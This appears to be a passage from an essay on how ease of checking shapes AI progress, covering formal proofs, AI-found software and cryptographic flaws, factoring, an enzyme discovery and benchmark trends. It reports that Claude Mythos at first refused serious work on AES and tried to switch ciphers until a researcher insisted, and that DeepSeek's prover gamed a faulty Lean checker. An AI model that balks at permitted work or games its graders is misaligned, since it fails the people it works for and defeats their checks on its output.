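Models still fail to complete some proofs. In an account from the programming-language project Fiducia, one person ran Claude on a Rocq proof for four days, spent about $3,000 and compiled the code more than 3,000 times. Five lemmas remained unproved. Rejecting faulty versions in Rocq took almost no effort, but Claude's attempts only came close to a proof. According to Lean (2026), a presentation from June, tools that turn code and its specification into proof obligations inside a proof assistant had not yet scaled.

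### Bugs that the proofs didn't cover

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review the code, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. So far, the faults in verified software have mostly been in places that no proof covered.

One test of this used a compression program with correctness proofs in Lean. According to a quotation in jmason.ie (2026), 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered, but there were two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program stop working, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

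The post on kirancodes.me explains the runtime bug, which was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. An attacker makes a 156-byte ZIP file with a false data size of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The runtime adds a few bytes to this size to calculate how much memory to reserve. The sum is too large for 64 bits and wraps round past zero to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read an enormous amount of data into them.

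Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examines a similar case in a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. The system had a bug even though a security team had formally verified strong properties of some of its parts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream within a year, but isn't confident in a system just because someone calls it formally verified, since people mean very different things by the phrase.

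In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a piece of Anthropic's own software. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very effective way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't show that the software is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to the specification, the model of the system, and the choice of assumptions.

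Statement fidelity, or whether a formal statement matches what people intended, is a bigger problem in software than in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and hasn't changed since the seventeenth century, whereas a payroll system has too many requirements for one line, and they change with the tax law. Only parts of software, such as compression, cryptography and memory safety, have goals that are short and stable enough to state as a theorem.

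### Twenty-three thousand possible flaws

Security researchers also use AI to look for flaws without proving anything. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%). Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and merged 97 fixes.

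The theory section's examples needed a checker because most attempts were wrong. Here, about nine in ten of the reviewed findings were right, and people still became the bottleneck. If each of the 21,119 remaining candidates took two hours to review, one full-time reviewer would need about 21 years, not counting the time maintainers would spend writing and testing fixes. A high success rate reduces the time people waste on wrong findings, but the correct ones still take time to review and fix.

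The 90.8% may also give too favorable a picture, since the firms may have started with the most convincing candidates. The share also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

### Two attacks, only one of which anyone can run

Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in codes and digital signatures, comes close to a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Mythos Preview developed, each of which cost about $100,000 in computing. One is easy to check because anyone with a large enough server can run it, and the other is far too slow to run.

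The attack that can be run is on HAWK, a method for signing messages that was a candidate for a US standard. It recovers the secret key that only the signer should have. To check it, a researcher generates a random key, runs the attack and sees whether it returns that key. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, which is 355 core-hours, or about $18 at five cents per core-hour. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, acknowledged the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement.

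The check covers only the small version, HAWK-256, which the designers had published as a challenge for attackers. Experts had thought breaking it took about 2^64 steps, but the attack needs about 2^38, roughly 67 million times fewer. For the larger HAWK-512, Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, interprets the attack paper as lowering the estimated security from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to 81. Each bit doubles the work, so nobody can run the attack at that size, and these figures depend on an estimate of how the work grows with size.

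The second attack is on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how large the safety margin is. Earlier attacks on seven rounds had to try 256 guesses at one stage. Mythos found a way to compare data that gives the same result whichever guess is right, so the attacker can skip the guessing. The new comparison takes more computing, which is why the overall gain is 200 to 800 times rather than 256. The attack is still impractical because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than 10^15 years at a billion messages a second.

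Mythos found the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to check the argument and be confident in it. The team spent several hundred hours on the validation and the paper. None of them was a cryptography expert, so specialists might have been faster.

The two cases separate the effect of checking on discovery from its effect on trust. Mythos found the AES attack about as quickly and cheaply as the HAWK attack, even though nobody could run it. This counts against the idea that AI needs a complete, easy check to find new results, although Mythos could still test smaller hypotheses by experiment. Confirmation took far longer for AES, as expected when checking is harder. Two cases can't settle the matter, but few other comparisons hold the model, the company and the budget so nearly constant.

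In a later result that fits the same pattern, Mythos found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic is much more confident in Mythos's attack because the researchers can run it, although they haven't yet worked out why some keys are harder to recover than others. They say they spent most of their time over the preceding months verifying Claude's results.

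However, people did more than check the work. Mythos at first refused to work seriously on AES, on the grounds that so many experts had studied it. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new, and at one point it tried to switch to a different cipher.

Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, finds it concerning that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a combination of tools that specialists already knew. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without searching well enough to find the attack, although anyone with a good attack could have confirmed it in hours.

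### Factoring records

Factoring is a stronger example of the same point. A security company published the RSA numbers, each the product of two large primes, as factoring challenges. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that Claude had helped to factor RSA-896, which has 270 digits, 16 days after the 260-digit RSA-260 was factored. A computer can multiply two factors of about 135 digits in around a microsecond, and anyone can compare the product with the published number, so no expert has to read a formal statement.

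Researchers factored the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020 with about 2,700 core-years of computing, but RSA-260 wasn't factored until 2026. Checking an answer was equally easy throughout those six years. That ease can explain why mathematicians and cryptographers accept a factorization within minutes, but not why this one came when it did. Better models, better algorithms or more computing may have made the difference.

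### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in early October that nobody yet knew what the system does.

The claims in the announcement take very different amounts of work to check. Anyone with access to the databases can confirm within minutes that the DNA sequences exist. It is harder to decide whether the discovery is new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. To learn what the enzymes do, someone has to make them in living cells or a test tube and try them on possible targets, and growing bacteria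 takes just as long when the hypothesis comes from a computer.

Scientists took 20 years to get from noticing CRISPR's sequence to confirming its function. Researchers in Japan noticed the odd repeating DNA in 1987. In 2005 several groups saw that the stretches between the repeats matched viruses, which suggested a defence against infection. Scientists at the food company Danisco confirmed this by experiment in 2007, and in 2012 other researchers showed that they could direct one of the CRISPR enzymes to cut chosen DNA. The experiment accounts for only part of those 20 years, because for most of that time few people were studying CRISPR and nobody knew what to test. But even if AI had suggested the right function in 1987, someone would still have had to do the experiment.

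If confirming the new system's function took six months, or about 4,400 hours, the 21-hour search would be about half a percent of the total, and an instant search would save almost no time. The theory section's fourth prediction is that fields like this should accumulate candidates faster than confirmed results. The enzyme is only one example of that, and it came within weeks of the debate, so it doesn't show how large the backlog will become.

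### Progress on freelance work

The strongest evidence against the importance of easy checking comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often human evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If progress depended on easy checking, it should have been slow here, because no program can make that judgement.

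Over nearly the same period, the best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of problems with known answers, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. A program marks the problems by comparing the model's answer with the right one. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved that September.

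Progress on the task with the automatic check looks much faster, but how much faster depends on how one measures it.

| Measure | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5% to 97.6% | 2.5% to 41.3% |
| Gain in percentage points | 92.6 | 38.8 |
| New score divided by old score | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| New odds of success divided by old odds | about 770 | about 27 |

The ratio of the two scores is close to 1, but mathematics has far higher odds of success, because a score of 97.6% means about 41 successes for every failure.

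These figures can't be compared fairly, because a score depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A modest improvement in a model can take it from solving almost none to almost all of a set of problems that are about equally hard, but it raises the score less when some tasks are easy and others extremely hard. Freelance projects vary enormously in difficulty, while Epoch AI chose the Tier 4 problems to be hard for experts.

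The standards for success differ too. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, but evaluators may disagree about a design or a video, and a second professional might not match the first on the same project. So even an excellent worker might score below 100% on the index. Epoch AI also revised the Tier 4 problems between the launch and the final score, which makes the first and last scores less comparable.

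GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's announcement. This comparison at least holds the model fixed. The gap is consistent with AI being better at work that can be checked automatically, but it could also arise because freelance projects are harder for AI for other reasons, such as their length or the number of programs a worker has to use.

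A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, that fields without an automatic check barely advance. Skills from mathematics and programming may carry over to other work, which Karpathy allowed for. Many projects may also have requirements that a program can check, such as that code runs or that a drawing has the right dimensions. AI companies may also have trained their models on similar tasks with graders of their own. The index measures what a model can do, not how it learned, so it can't show which of these explanations hold.

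### Substitutes for a proof checker

In fields without a proof-checking kernel, people have found other ways to make checking easier. Each replaces the question they care about with one that is simpler to answer.

Cryptographers publish weakened versions of their schemes. One of these, HAWK-256, exists so that someone can demonstrate in hours a flaw that would be impossible to demonstrate at full size. To make such tests more routine, Anthropic worked with academics on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing language models. A flaw in a weakened version is convincing evidence only if it also affects the real one, and judging that often takes an expert. An attack on seven rounds of AES, for example, does not break the ten-round version. The HAWK attack does carry over to larger keys, though the amount of computation it would need is less certain.

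Simulators replace a physical test with a calculation. The no-crash proofs use one in a sense, since they apply to a modelled processor rather than a real one. This substitution is fairly safe because engineers build RISC-V processors to a written standard. Cells have no such standard, so scientists have to infer a biological simulator from experiments, and it may be wrong about conditions they haven't tested. Catalini and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to simulate physics and cause and effect well enough to work out good decisions in unfamiliar settings. If so, much of the checking would move from the laboratory to the computer, but scientists would first have to test the simulator against experiments.

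A rubric is a list of points that a person or program uses to mark a piece of work. It turns a vague judgement into several simpler ones, and works best for qualities an expert can list in advance. A rubric for a logo can cover the file format, the colours and the client's name, but someone still has to decide whether the logo is good. A model that trains on the rubric will learn to satisfy the list even when the work is poor, as DeepSeek's prover learned to write proofs that a faulty version of Lean accepted.

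Rubrics also create a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse. Experts who write down how they judge work are producing training data for the systems that may replace them. Firms are also automating the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn, so fewer people become experts. If Catalini and colleagues are right, the supply of human checkers will shrink as demand for them grows. They argue this from a model and give no data on how quickly it is happening. Many young mathematicians now say they are less likely to stay in the field, which is at least consistent with the argument.

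AI judges are the cheapest substitute, and DeepSeek's proof grader showed how much a model can learn from one. They are less dependable for scientific papers. Zong and Zhang cite two 2025 error-detection benchmarks for research papers as evidence that automated checkers still miss many serious errors. Models have improved a lot since those benchmarks came out, and AI now seems to catch many errors in mathematics papers. But a mathematics paper contains most of what a reader needs to find its errors. An AI judge can spot a faulty statistical test in a biology paper, but it can't tell from the text that someone mislabelled a sample.

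Replication is the closest thing many sciences have to a final check. Zong and Zhang describe a ladder of checks. Running a paper's code shows only that it produces the outputs in the paper. Reproducing the analysis, with much the same data and procedure, shows that the reported results follow. An independent replication tests the finding with new data. The last rung is successful use, such as another group building on the result. AI can make the lower rungs much less work, since an agent can download and run code. The upper rungs take as much time and money as collecting the new data.

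### Papers that nobody has checked

The number of papers waiting for any of these checks is growing quickly. Zong and Zhang report that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18% a year. The 2025 conference used more than 20,000 reviewers. If each paper gets three reviews, reviewers would write about three each on average, and they don't have to rerun any experiments.

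Machine learning's claims are easy to check by the standards of most sciences, because the field needs no wet laboratory and much of its evidence consists of programs that can be rerun. It still has a large backlog, partly because large experiments need expensive computing and partly because reviewers get little credit for rerunning them, so checks that are technically possible often aren't done. The backlog's growth can't all be due to AI, because most of the years in which it grew came before language models could write a passable paper, and interest in the field was also growing quickly.

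### Separating checking from other advantages

To find out how much ease of checking matters, one would need to compare tasks that share the other advantages of mathematics, such as plentiful text, clear goals and no need for physical materials, but are easier or harder to check. The table gives a rough judgement of the tasks discussed here.

| Task | Cheap, reliable check | Needs only a computer | Clear goal |
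|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem with a Lean statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factoring a large number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking HAWK-256 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speeding up the attack on seven-round AES | No | Yes | Yes |
| Showing that a program can't crash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Showing that a program does what its users need | No | Yes | Often not |
| Finding out what an enzyme does | No | No | Yes |
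| Completing a freelance project | No | Mostly | Partly |

The answers in the columns are mostly correlated, so a simple comparison of mathematics with biology is weak evidence about the effect of checking. For the enzyme, the missing check is a laboratory experiment.

AES is the most informative exception. It has a clear goal, which is to use fewer steps than the best published attack, and a long line of published research, and it needs no laboratory. It lacks only one important advantage, an easy check of the final result, and Mythos still succeeded. This suggests that a clear goal and plenty of literature can be enough for a strong model to find a result. But Mythos probably learned its skills partly from tasks that a program could check, so its success doesn't show that it could have learned them without such checks.

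Clear goals may also explain some of what looks like an effect of checking. A precise specification makes a program checkable, but it also gives the AI system a clear goal. To separate these effects, an experiment could give two groups of agents the same precise specification and let only one group run the proof checker. Requena and colleagues ran a similar comparison for theorems, testing models with and without Lean's error messages, but most of the gain may have come from fixing errors in the Lean code.

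The pattern of adoption raises the same difficulty. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to become popular were in areas where people can check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, but they don't rate tasks for verifiability and compare the ratings with use. The internet also supplies an enormous number of examples in these areas, and mistakes there usually do little harm. People also ask chatbots about their symptoms and legal rights, though most of them can't check the answers in seconds or at all. They use the answers anyway because an appointment with a doctor or a lawyer costs more than they are willing to pay.
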